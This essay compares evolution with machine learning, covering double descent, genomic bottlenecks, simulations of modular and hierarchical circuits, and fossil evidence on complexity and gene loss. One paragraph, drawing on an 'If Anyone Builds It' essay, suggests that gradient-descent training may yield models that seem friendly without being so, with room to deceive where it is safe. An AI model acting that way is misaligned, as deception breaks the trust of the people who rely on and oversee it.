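Watson and colleagues say that trial and error changes a connection in the same direction as a calculated learning rule does, at least in the limit where changes affect one connection at a time. For larger networks, they rely on results about artificial neural networks that store patterns, complete partial ones and group similar ones. These results carry over only if genes combine their inputs in much the same way as artificial neurons do. *How to fit in* objects that earlier models made assumptions common for neural networks but wrong for genes, such as allowing negative concentrations of gene products. Its own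 models remove some of these assumptions, and the cells in them still generalized in some cases.

Memory can also be mistaken for abstraction. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* describes several species of *Pheidole* ants that do not normally produce the huge "supersoldiers" found in some related species, but did when researchers induced them in the laboratory. According to the review, this suggests that the ants had kept an unused developmental programme for 45 to 60 million years. Even if they did, reproducing an old body plan does not require an abstract representation of it.

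Watson and colleagues' example of recursion is the major evolutionary transitions, in which separate replicators became parts of a larger one. Molecules joined into chromosomes, simple cells into complex cells, and cells into animals and plants. They compare this to deep learning because each new level of organisation builds on relationships that evolved at the level below. Each level did form from the one before it, but this part of the comparison is an analogy, because a new level of organisation isn't necessarily a new level of abstraction. An animal is made of cells, but that alone does not make it a more general description of anything its cells encode.

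### More parameters or more variety

Steven Frank makes a different argument in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (2026). An animal's nervous system might recognise the exact outline of a rattlesnake and miss other snakes, or it might recognise what snakes have in common. Frank uses double descent, a discovery from machine learning, to work out which kind of solution evolution tends to find.

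As a model gains parameters, its error on new data usually first falls, then rises as the model starts to memorize chance patterns in its training data. The error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit the data exactly. After that it often falls again, and very large models can have the lowest error. One explanation is that large models can fit the data in many ways, and the simple ways occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to land on one. Another is that a model needs spare parameters to keep real patterns separate from chance ones.

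Frank treats regulatory connections as the parameters, past environments as the training data and new environments as the test data. On this view, organisms with more complex gene regulation should find more general solutions, so yeast should generalize better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single-celled ones. Frank also predicts that older regulatory circuits will generalize better than recent ones, because error can fall a second time as training continues.

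The paper contains no new data, and its central step is an analogy. Theorists developed the explanations of double descent mainly for artificial learning systems. The argument about the size of regions might apply to selection, since random mutations are also more likely to land in large regions. However, nobody has shown that the space of possible gene regulation has the structure this argument requires. Double descent also occurs in linear regression, where the features never change, so it need not involve abstraction.

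In Frank's argument the driver is the number of adjustable parameters, whereas in the recursive-abstraction hypothesis it is the variety of the environment. The two predictions can conflict. When Raventós and colleagues made their smaller transformers wider or deeper, the networks needed more training tasks before they switched to the general method. This suggests that a more complex organism might have more capacity to memorize the same range of environments. Variety also matters in Frank's argument, because a lineage whose past environments varied mostly in one way may do badly when they vary in another. Extra parameters are supposed to reduce that damage by spreading out the errors, so they can partly substitute for variety.

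Researchers disagree about how strongly evolution penalizes complexity. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris and colleagues (2017) used simulations to argue that a fitness penalty on regulatory connections helps a lineage generalize, as penalties on complexity do in machine learning. An earlier version of the paper (2015) calls the pressure from this penalty ubiquitous. Frank says that biology tends not to penalize complexity strongly. Both could be partly right if an organism has many potential connections but uses few of them. In that case, the number of parameters would be a poor guide to how general its solutions are.

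### Four differences

Gradient descent adjusts every weight at each step. A mutation usually changes the genome in one place, and then has to spread through a population because of its own average effect. If its advantage is much smaller than one divided by the effective population size, chance determines whether it spreads. Gradient descent has no such threshold, so it can build a solution from millions of adjustments that each have almost no effect. The threshold gives some reason to expect more general solutions from evolution, since a mutation that helps slightly in many situations has a larger total effect than one that helps slightly in only one. But a mutation that helps a great deal in one common situation also passes the threshold.

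Selection also gains information slowly. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an If Anyone Builds It essay comparing the two optimizers, estimates that human ancestors gained a handful of bits per generation, but does not derive the figure. A simple calculation gives a similar number. If a couple has eight children and their genes decide which two become parents, selection keeps one in four, which provides two bits. At that rate, 100,000 generations would supply 25 kilobytes. The true limit could be higher, because the calculation treats each genome as a unit, while sexual reproduction shuffles genes into new combinations and lets selection act on many of them partly independently. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates a separate adjustment for each of billions of weights from every batch of data, although many of those adjustments are redundant.

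A population's fitness target changes over time, partly because of the population itself. When prey become faster, predators need to be faster too. The proofs that selection follows a gradient assume a fixed target, and without one there may be no single score that keeps improving. How quickly the target changes probably affects how abstract the representations become. If habitats alternate quickly, a lineage can gain most from whatever works in all of them, as with the limbs. If each habitat lasts for a million years, the lineage can adapt to the details of the current one and lose its adaptations to the previous one. Engineers, by contrast, usually shuffle their training data so that a network keeps training on every kind of example.

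The fourth difference is what the optimizer can change. If Anyone Builds It notes that gradient descent sets the numbers in a fixed architecture, while selection can find new ways for genes to build an organism. An eight-layer network still has eight layers after training, whereas evolution can duplicate a gene or add a stage of development, and so in principle add a new level. That removes one obstacle to recursion, but doesn't cause recursion to happen.

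### The genome as a bottleneck

The genome is also small compared with the brain it helps to build. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, and that a list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. The genome therefore has to store rules for wiring, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours". The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to list the worm's connections. It can hold about 200 million bits, and the worm's 302 neurons have at most about 90,000 possible connections.

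Evolution may find more general solutions than gradient descent because a small genome has no room for a long list of special cases. If Anyone Builds It applies this argument to honesty and friendship. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, but their genes had no room to specify every situation in which deception is safe. Making people who really were friendly was a simpler way to get the same effect. A model trained by gradient descent can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so there is less pressure to find the simple solution.

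The counterargument is that the simplest rule that works may be a shortcut. Sea turtle hatchlings, for example, find the water partly by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon. This rule takes little space in a genome and works on a dark beach, but near a town it leads the turtles towards street lamps. A larger genome might have had room for a better description of the sea.

Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments give some support to both arguments. They used a small network, standing for the genome, to generate the weights of a larger one. With 322 times fewer parameters than the larger network, the small network generated weights that made the larger one 94 percent accurate on handwritten digits before any training of its own. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) similarly reports networks that had much simpler weights than directly trained ones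 and performed as well.

Compression improved transfer in some tests and not in others:

| Trained on | Then tested on | Effect of the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothing | Learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights |
| Photographs, first two layers only | House numbers | Learned faster than with an uncompressed copy of the same layers |
| Photographs, last two layers only | House numbers | Learned more slowly than a network with random weights |
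| Running in a simulated cheetah's body | The same body with 50 percent more gravity | Learned much faster than an uncompressed copy |

The uncompressed cheetahs often moved by tumbling or sliding on their backs, which earned a good score but did not work under stronger gravity. The compressed ones ran normally. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that the digit task was too simple to require general properties of images. If so, a bottleneck favours a short description of whatever the data contain, and whether that description is general depends on how varied the data are. They did not test this by varying the breadth of one kind of data under the same compression.

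Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent to train both the genome and the larger network, so the experiments also show what a bottleneck does under gradient descent. Each "generation" passed what it had learned back to the genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Selection might not find the same compressed solutions.

For people, the bottleneck applies most clearly to abilities present at birth. What an adult brain has learned from experience never had to fit into the genome. If evolution mainly supplied a learning algorithm, the small genome may be a reason to expect that algorithm to be general, but this does not mean everything it learns will be general too.

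## Simulated evolution in fixed and changing environments

Researchers can rerun the history of a simulated lineage in a more varied world, which is impossible with a real one. They choose what the environment rewards, let a population of circuits or programs mutate and compete for thousands of generations, and then examine the structure of the winners. Because the organisms are tiny and researchers design their environments, these experiments can show what selection can do under known conditions, but not how often it does so in nature.

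### Goals that share sub-problems

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published an early experiment of this kind in 2005, with electronic circuits whose goal changed from time to time. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, used circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. A string of bits served as the genome and specified the wiring. Each circuit had four inputs, and its first goal was

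(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

so it had to output 1 if x and y differed or if w and z differed. In the fixed environment, this goal never changed. In the changing one, the goal switched every 20 generations over a run of 100,000. A switch replaced one XOR with EQ, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are the same, or changed it back.

All versions of the goal have the same sub-problems: comparing x with y, comparing w with z, and combining the answers. A network is modular if it has clusters of closely connected units with few connections between clusters. The circuits did not become modular under the fixed goal, even though it has separate parts, but under the switching goals they evolved a module for each sub-problem.

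Replacing one XOR with EQ reverses the correct answer for 8 of the 16 possible inputs. After a few thousand generations in the changing environment, circuits could usually adapt to this change with one or two mutations, often within a single generation. Circuits from the fixed environment needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. Parter and colleagues traced the quick changes to a few positions in the genome, which they call genetic triggers. One circuit that had evolved under three goals could switch to either of the other two goals through a mutation at a single position.

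*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of why shared sub-problems favour modules and speed up evolution. A much simpler example gives some idea of how this can happen. Suppose a system computes ax + by and has to output 1 when x and y are both 1. Then a + b must be 1. If a second environment sets x to 1 and y to −1 and still requires an output of 1, then a − b must also be 1. Each environment alone allows infinitely many solutions that mix the two inputs, but the only solution that works in both is a = 1 and b = 0, which separates the inputs by ignoring y.

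Variety has this effect only if the environments share the right structure. If the second environment required an output of 3, the only solution would be a = 2 and b = −1, which mixes the inputs. In the circuit experiments, switching between randomly chosen goals typically caused what Parter and colleagues call confusion, because no circuit could adapt quickly to both goals. Some unrelated pairs of goals did have solutions only a few mutations apart. Lineages that alternated between such goals evolved to switch quickly, but they didn't become modular and generally did very poorly on new goals.

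The researchers also took populations that had evolved under switching goals and kept the last goal constant, with a slight penalty for using more than ten gates. Within a few tens of generations, the circuits were much less likely to produce useful new functions by mutation. The modular circuits had usually contained more gates than the goal required, so selection for smaller circuits removed the modular structure, which no longer brought any benefit.

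### Familiar parts in new combinations

Quick switching between old goals could be a form of memory. To test for a more general ability, Parter and colleagues gave the populations new goals. They also studied simulated RNA molecules, where the goal was to fold into a target shape. In the changing environment, the target switched between combinations of hairpins and open loops.

Populations from the changing environment adapted faster than those from the fixed one when a new goal combined familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. When the two kinds of population competed directly, starting in equal numbers, descendants of those from the changing environment took over in about 75 percent of the runs with circuits and 68 percent of the runs with RNA. This is a moderate advantage over the 50 percent expected by chance.

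The researchers then replaced one part of the goal with a part that no ancestor had encountered, such as an AND in place of an XOR. Circuits from the changing environment still adapted faster and won about 70 percent of the contests, but the RNA molecules had no significant advantage. With completely random goals, circuits from the two environments were equally likely to win. Varied goals in the past therefore helped only with new goals that could be divided in the same way as the old ones.

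The effects of mutations were also more confined to the mutated module in circuits from the changing environment. On the researchers' scale, a mutation's average effect on other modules fell from 0.04 to 0.01, while its effect on its own module rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.14. This is useful if the next environment changes only one part of the goal.

Parter and colleagues found that the more goals a population had experienced, the more alike its genomes became. An RNA loop that must be a single mutation away from a hairpin has to meet strict sequence requirements, whereas a loop that never has to become a hairpin can have almost any sequence. Each genome therefore stored more information about the range of past environments.

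### From three body plans to eight

In *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, Kouvaris and colleagues examined abstraction that belongs to a lineage rather than an individual. Each organism was a gene-regulatory network that produced an adult with 16 traits. The traits formed four groups, which the researchers drew as insect parts, such as the antennae or the front wings. Each part had two useful forms, and combining them gave a class of eight body plans after the researchers excluded mirror-image versions, in which every trait has the opposite value.

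Selection favoured only three of the eight, one after another. The researchers then kept the evolved connections between genes, started development from random states and recorded which body plans appeared. If evolution had captured the general pattern, all eight should appear. How often the environment changed had a large effect:

| Generations before each change | Body plans that development favoured |
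|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise that selection had never favoured |
| 40,000 | All three past targets and, less often, three new members of the class |
| 2,000,000 | The first two targets |
| 4,000,000 | The first target only |

When the environment changed very rapidly, the population settled on the most common form of each part, which was the best single body plan on average. When it changed very slowly, the population lost the ability to produce all but the earliest targets. The population generalized somewhat at intermediate rates, but it did not produce the whole class at any rate.

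The reason may be that three examples are too few to reveal which parts are independent. Two parts with two forms each look unrelated only if they match in exactly half of the body plans, which is impossible with three plans. Every pair of parts therefore looks related even if it isn't. If two parts match in two of the three plans, their average correlation is 1/3, compared with a perfect correlation between traits within the same part. A lineage that learns all these correlations will reproduce chance correlations from its history along with the general rule.

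Kouvaris and colleagues tried three remedies from machine learning. Adding random noise to the targets helped slightly, but only delayed the lineage's specialization in past targets. A fitness cost that kept connections weak stopped further specialization, but development still did not produce the whole class of eight body plans. A cost that favoured fewer connections worked completely, and development then produced all eight. This cost pushes every connection towards zero with equal force, so it can eliminate the weak connections between parts and keep the strong ones within them.

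All these comparisons used three past environments, so the penalty on connections, not more variety, accounts for the difference between partial and full generalization. The penalty had to be moderate. It worked at strengths from 0.15 to 0.35, but at 0.4 the lineage learned nothing from its past. It also worked because the parts were independent. In a world where long front wings are usually, but not always, useful together with a long tail, the same penalty might remove a connection the lineage needs.

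### Costs for connections in a fixed environment

Real nerve fibres take up space and energy. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether this alone could produce modules in a fixed environment. They reused a task from the earlier work on switching goals, in which a small neural network takes eight pixels as input and outputs whether there is an object on both the left and the right side. Some populations evolved for performance alone. In the others, a quarter of the selection decisions also took account of the total squared length of the connections.

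The researchers measured modularity by Q, the share of connections that lie within modules minus the share one would expect by chance. Two equal modules with no connections between them have a Q of 0.5, and if a tenth of the connections cross over, Q is about 0.4. After 25,000 generations in the same environment, the results were:

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
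| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| A unit with the exact answer for each side | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt to "left or right" instead of "left and right" | 65 | 3 |

In a fixed environment, a connection cost made networks about as modular as the most effective schedule of switching goals did. Combining the two made networks more modular than either did alone. Networks with a connection cost were still modular when the goals changed too slowly to have much effect by themselves.

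This makes it hard to infer from an organism's structure how varied its past environments were. If an animal's brain or gene network has clear modules, its ancestors may have lived in changing environments, or selection may have favored less wiring. Clune and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change by recombining the same sub-problems, or whether they change often enough to produce modules.

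The experiment challenges the idea that modules must have evolved because they are useful for adapting to new environments. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* presents it instead as a challenge to explanations of modularity that consider only selective forces, but the connection cost is also a selective force.

The experiment is also evidence against the necessity claim, at least for small tasks. The researchers searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and cost, and found networks that performed perfectly at every level of modularity. The task has only 256 possible input patterns and every network is tested on all of them, so there are no new cases on which a non-modular network that happens to give the right answers could fail. The cost removed such networks even though they performed perfectly.

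The penalty for extra gates in Parter and colleagues' experiment seems to have had the opposite effect, since it helped to eliminate circuits that could adapt readily to change. This may be because sharing a gate between two modules reduces the number of gates but ties the modules together, whereas a penalty for connections discourages such ties. The experiments used different networks and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, the effect can depend on whether units or connections are penalized, so a general appeal to economy is too vague.

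### Networks that solve a problem in stages

A network can have modules that don't form levels. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) therefore used a problem with three levels. A network receives eight bits, and the straightforward method is to combine them in pairs with AND, combine the four results in pairs with XOR, and combine the last two with AND. The environment rewarded only the final answer.

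A network that always answers "false" is right for 220 of the 256 input patterns. A network that solves one half of the problem perfectly and gives that result as its answer is right for only 196. Selection on the final answer can therefore favour a network that has solved nothing over one that has solved half the problem.

Networks that evolved for performance alone tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer. They eventually performed about as well as networks that were also penalized for their connections, but were significantly less hierarchical and solved fewer of the intermediate sub-problems. So a hierarchical task was not enough to produce a hierarchical solution. The penalized networks solved the problem in stages and found solutions faster.

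The researchers also moved networks that had solved one problem perfectly to another problem that shared some sub-problems. In all three versions of this test, networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted in fewer generations than those that had evolved without one. Networks selected to have a low connection cost without being modular also adapted in fewer generations. These were no more modular than the control networks, but they were more hierarchical. Hierarchy therefore seems to help independently of modularity, although Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that having fewer connections to adjust could explain some or all of the benefit.

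The hierarchy score measures how unevenly influence is distributed among a network's units, based only on which connections exist. Among random networks that had never evolved or performed any task, those with low connection costs also tended to be hierarchical, so a high score does not by itself mean that selection built anything. The researchers' separate test of function provides stronger evidence. For each sub-problem, they checked whether the output of a unit, or the summed output of a group of units in the same layer, could distinguish "true" from "false" on every possible input.

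### Rewards for simpler functions

The strongest evidence that evolution needs intermediate rewards comes from digital organisms. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Programs received more processing time for performing any of nine logic functions. The most difficult was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they agree. EQU requires at least five NAND operations, and performing it multiplied the processing time a program received by 32.

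| What the environment rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations that failed had tried more genomes, about 21.5 million different ones on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations that received every reward. The simpler rewards played the same role as the shorter products in a staircase function or the early symmetrical pictures on Picbreeder.

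EQU did not depend on a reward for any particular simpler function. It evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments in which one or two of those functions brought no reward. Some populations also reached EQU through a harmful mutation. In one lineage, a mutation destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Harmful mutations were necessary in this way in 3 of the 23 successful populations, so populations can sometimes get through a short stretch of unrewarded mutations to reach the next reward.

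Lenski and colleagues also tested whether EQU depended on earlier functions. In the first program to perform EQU in one population, they replaced each of the 60 instructions in turn with one that does nothing. Replacing any one of 35 instructions eliminated EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. Testing the recursion claim requires this kind of intervention, and the result here was positive.

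But in 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU destroyed at least one simpler function. A complex ability can therefore develop from simpler ones without those simpler ones remaining as the lower levels of a hierarchy.

The environment with all nine rewards was broader than the environment with one, but the additional functions were also easier than EQU, and several were steps on the way to it. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly support the breadth claim. As with Daniely's labels, the functions' range of difficulty may matter more than their number. One could test this by rewarding eight additional functions that are all as difficult as EQU.

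### Mutations, starting conditions and fitness landscapes

Later simulations suggest that the effect of changing environments is less dependable. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, a 2015 study of hosts and parasites, found no increase in modularity at any setting when the whole target pattern alternated. Modularity also did not evolve when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest, so the first result may not be due simply to the alternating targets having no constant part that a module could preserve. The networks could still produce new responses because they had become highly sensitive to mutations.

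Modularity also depends on how mutations work. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random number to the strength of a connection with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. Multiplying a strength of 0.01 by 1.5 changes it by only 0.005, whereas adding 0.5 makes the connection strong. Weak connections therefore tend to stay weak under multiplication. When the goals were modular, only multiplication produced modular networks.

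Whitelam and colleagues' theorems connecting selection with gradient descent assume additive mutations, so they may describe the case in which modules are least likely to form. Kouvaris and colleagues also used additive mutations, which may partly explain why their lineages generalized fully only when selection penalized connections. The study of mutation rules argues that multiplicative mutations model biology better. If so, real organisms might become modular under weaker pressure than these simulations suggest.

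The range of conditions within one environment also matters. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, gene networks first evolved to produce one pattern of activity and then to produce two. Modularity then increased, and it increased more when the networks had fewer connections or when their starting states were disturbed more often. A harmful connection between modules may cause trouble only from certain starting states, so a network that starts from many different states exposes more of these connections to selection. This result fits the hypothesis fairly well, because the disturbances broaden the conditions a network faces without adding new goals.

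More recent work suggests that results from a few model systems may not generalize. *The variability of evolvability* compared variable environments on different fitness landscapes, which describe how genes relate to reproductive success. Whether and how populations became better at adapting varied so much between landscapes that the pattern of selection alone could not predict it. In some cases, populations found regions of the landscape where evolving in one environment also increased their fitness in the other.

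A changing environment could make gene networks more complicated without making them more abstract. *Evolutionary Simulations Reveal Role for Genomic Recombination* suggests that a population may meet a new target by adding connections that cancel old ones, instead of removing the old ones. Such a network contains leftovers from many environments rather than a general rule. The paper also reports that networks reached their final level of complexity faster when the environment changed.

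Living bacteria have evolved another way to cope with alternating environments. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two states. One lineage evolved a short repeated DNA sequence in a regulatory gene that mutated very easily and worked as a switch. Like the genetic triggers in the circuits, it allowed quick and reversible changes. But such a switch can store both states without representing anything they have in common.

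### Modules as abstractions

A module can be an abstraction in a modest sense. An XOR module has the same output whether its inputs are both 0 or both 1, so the output shows that the inputs match but not which value they share. Similarly, the unit that detects an object on the left in Clune and colleagues' networks has the same output for several different patterns of pixels. Both can also contribute to a new goal, as when "left and right" becomes "left or right", so they are not specific to one task.

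A modular wiring diagram is weaker evidence. In Clune and colleagues' experiment, networks with separate modules for the left and right inputs did not always have a unit with the exact answer for each side. Penalizing connections increased modularity even when the task was to report whether any four pixels were black, which requires information from the whole image and has no left and right sub-problems. In the RNA experiments, every molecule that folded into the right shape was modular by definition, so only how readily it changed could provide evidence about its past.

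The evolved developmental networks are perhaps the clearest case. With a penalty on the number of connections, 16 traits that could at first vary separately came to vary as four independent parts, and these parts could form body plans that selection had never favoured. The networks thus stored a general description of past environments in the way genes produce traits. However, this description has only one level of abstraction, and the researchers had built the four parts into the environment.

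The experiments provide less evidence about whether variety adds levels. Mengistu and colleagues obtained two levels of intermediate results, but they used one fixed problem and set the number of layers beforehand. Parter and colleagues varied the goals, but always divided them into the same two comparisons and a final combination. A direct test would allow evolution to add layers and compare environments that vary at different levels. If the hypothesis is right, modules for the comparisons should evolve when only the comparisons change, and larger modules made of those smaller ones should evolve when whole groups of comparisons also change places.

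## Complexity and brain size in living and fossil organisms

Real lineages have evolved for billions of years, whereas simulated populations evolve for thousands or millions of generations in worlds that researchers design. Some real lineages have become far more complex than their ancestors. Biologists have studied this change mainly by counting the parts and levels of organization in bodies and by measuring brain size. Neither bodily complexity nor brain size is the same as abstraction, though both are easily mistaken for it.

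A lobster's body plan is more complex than a millipede's in that it has more kinds of limb. A coral colony has one more level of organisation than a sea anemone, because it consists of many connected animals that each resemble an anemone. A monkey that treats all snakes alike has a more abstract representation of snakes than one that recognises only the snake that once bit it. A lineage can evolve more kinds of limb, more levels of organisation or more abstract representations without evolving the other two.

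### Counting levels

In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution, which they defined mainly as changes in how life stores and transmits information. In many of these transitions, independent units also joined into a larger one and could no longer reproduce on their own. For example, *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) describes the complex cell as most likely a union of a bacterium and another microbe, an archaeon.

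Only some of the eight transitions created a new level of organisation. The genetic code and human language changed how information is passed on, but neither created a new kind of individual (*Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*, 2025). Biologists interested in levels therefore concentrate on the transitions that did, such as the origins of complex cells, multicellular organisms and highly social insect colonies.

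Watson and colleagues compare these transitions to deep learning, but the usual explanation is cooperation. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (2023) describes an individual as a unit whose parts depend on each other, act together to reproduce and have little conflict. An animal's cells fit this description partly because they are close relatives. Cells could gain from cooperating in a uniform environment as well as a varied one, so a new level of organisation does not by itself show that the environment was varied.

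In *The hierarchical structure of organisms*, the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea (2001) uses a scale for fossils that counts an organism's levels, meaning its layers of parts within parts. He divides each level into sublevels according to how far the largest unit has become an individual. The highest level on Earth rose from the Archean, the eon that ended 2.5 billion years ago, to the early Phanerozoic, which began about 540 million years ago. On one reading of the fossils, almost all the sublevels appeared in order.

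Body size may explain some of this rise. A bacterium relies largely on diffusion to move materials around its cell, which limits how large it can grow. In *Hierarchical Complexity And The Size Limits Of Life*, Heim, Payne and colleagues attribute most of the increase in the size of organisms to two jumps in the number of levels, and much less to growth within a level. If large size is an advantage, selection could favour new levels because they allow organisms to grow larger.

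The evidence about body plans is weaker. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, separates four types of complexity: the number of different parts, the number of different interactions between them, the number of levels of parts within parts, and the number of levels in the chain of causes during development. This definition ignores whether the parts work, so a demolished car counts as complex. For animals as a whole, McShea found good evidence of an increase in only one type, and only early in the Phanerozoic. The types need not change together. In mammal backbones, complexity at one level is often a poor guide to complexity at another, according to *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (2023).

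One explanation McShea reviews is close to the breadth claim. In 1969, Conrad Waddington suggested that as species diversify, they create more complex niches, which more complex organisms then fill. McShea concluded that neither this explanation nor its rivals had solid empirical support. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* (2025) says that the shift towards empirical work McShea called for in 1991 has still not happened.

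### A random walk away from the minimum

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in the 1996 book *Full House* that complexity can increase without any evolutionary bias towards it. Life began near the lowest complexity at which an organism can survive. Lineages could become more complex but not much simpler, so random change was enough to raise the maximum.

Suppose 1,024 lineages start with the smallest workable number of parts. In each period, every lineage has an equal chance of gaining or losing one part, except that a lineage already at the minimum stays there instead of losing one. No lineage splits or dies out. The expected results are:

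| Periods | Lineages at the minimum | 1–2 extra parts | 3–4 extra parts | 5 or more | Average extra parts | Most extra parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 512 | 512 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 384 | 512 | 128 | 0 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 10 | 252 | 420 | 240 | 112 | 2.1 | 10 |

The maximum and the average both rise, although extra parts give no advantage. The minimum is still the most common state after ten periods, much as bacteria are still the most common organisms. McShea calls such a trend passive, as opposed to a driven trend, in which increases are more likely than decreases throughout the range.

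One can distinguish them by looking at lineages far from the minimum. After ten periods, 45 lineages have exactly five extra parts. The minimum cannot affect these lineages during the next five periods, so their average stays at five. If each lineage instead had a 60 percent chance of gaining a part and a 40 percent chance of losing one, the average would rise to six.

In 1994, McShea proposed three tests based on such differences:

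- Follow the simplest members of the group. In a driven trend they usually become more complex too, whereas in a passive trend they stay where they are.
- Compare ancestors with their descendants. Away from the minimum, increases should outnumber decreases only if the trend is driven.
- Examine a subgroup that lives far from the minimum. If the whole group has a long tail of complex species and the subgroup has a similar tail, this suggests a drive, because the minimum cannot have produced the tail in the subgroup.

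Bacteria, which are among the simplest organisms, still thrive, and this suggests that the trend toward complexity across life as a whole is passive. The evidence is weak, because a drive toward complexity in only some groups of animals would have left bacteria as they were.

Comparing the rates of increase and decrease provides better evidence. *Phylogenetic Tests of Directional Bias in Hierarchical Evolution* examined groups whose family trees include gains or losses of hierarchical levels or sublevels. Most of the analyses could not reject equal rates of increase and decrease, and several groups were biased towards decrease. Failing to reject equal rates does not prove that they are equal, especially when a tree contains few changes, but the results do not support a general drive towards more levels.

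Sublevels also appear in order in the fossil record, but this doesn't settle the matter, because they would do so without any drive. In the table, no lineage can have four extra parts before it has had three. The speed of the rise is harder to explain. *Three puzzles in hierarchical evolution* (McShea and Changizi, 2003) reports that new levels arose faster and faster, at least until the early Phanerozoic. In a simple random walk, a lineage typically takes four times as long to get twice as far, so new levels should arise more and more slowly unless the number of lineages or the rate of change increases. McShea had earlier called the acceleration tentative because of possible biases in the fossil record.

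Even a driven trend might not involve selection. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed a law that complexity increases on average when no selection, constraint or other force acts on it (summarised in *Towards a Research Programme Aiming at Causes and Consequences of Reticulate Evolution*, 2025). If a body has two identical segments, random changes will usually make them different, because few changes affect both in the same way. The body is then more complex by McShea's definition, but the segments need not represent anything about the environment.

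A passive trend can still involve plenty of selection. Selection might favour living in colonies in one lineage and living alone in another, and the two could balance out. The recursive-abstraction hypothesis predicts upward pressure only where environments are varied, so it does not require a drive across all life. A count of levels over time can't test this prediction because it doesn't separate varied habitats from uniform ones. Biologists would have to compare rates of increase in the two.

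### Lineages that lost their genes

Some lineages have become much simpler. In *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) studied bacteria that live inside the cells of planthoppers, insects that feed on plant sap. The bacteria, which mothers pass to their offspring, make amino acids that the sap lacks. One of them, *Vidania*, has the smallest known genomes of any bacterium, excluding bacteria that have become parts of cells, such as mitochondria.

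Other bacteria that live in insects have also lost most of their genes. Yasuda, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Reduced Complementary Genomes of Dual Bacterial Symbionts in the Mulberry Psyllid*, describe *Carsonella*, and *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers* (2025) compares *Tokpelaia* with *Buchnera*. Their genomes range widely in size:

| Bacterium | Where it lives | Genome size, in base pairs |
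|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | Animal guts and other habitats | about 4.6 million |
| *Pelagibacter ubique* | Free in the ocean | about 1.3 million |
| *Tokpelaia* | Planthoppers | about 2 million in some hosts, 632,000–677,000 in others |
| *Buchnera* | Aphids | 412,000–671,000 |
| *Carsonella* | Psyllids | 158,000–174,000 |
| *Vidania* | Planthoppers | 50,141–136,554 |

The two smallest *Vidania* genomes evolved independently from an ancestral genome about three times as large, in insect lineages that separated about 263 million years ago. The ancestor helped make seven amino acids for its host, but these two bacteria make only one, phenylalanine. In both insects, other bacteria carry genes for making most of the missing amino acids. Michalik and colleagues found no gene gains in *Vidania* or its ancient partner, *Sulcia*.

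Parasites can lose genes in a similar way. *Marked Genome Reduction Driven by a Parasitic Lifestyle* (Nakayama, Harada and colleagues, 2025) reports such a loss in bacteria that probably live as parasites in a single-celled ocean organism.

The inside of an insect cell is probably a steadier environment than most, so these losses fit the reverse of the breadth claim, that a narrower environment leads to less structure. But selection may have little to do with the losses. Yasuda and colleagues say that bacteria confined to hosts accumulate slightly harmful mutations, which greatly reduce their genomes. Selection is weak in small, isolated populations, so a lineage can lose even useful genes by chance.

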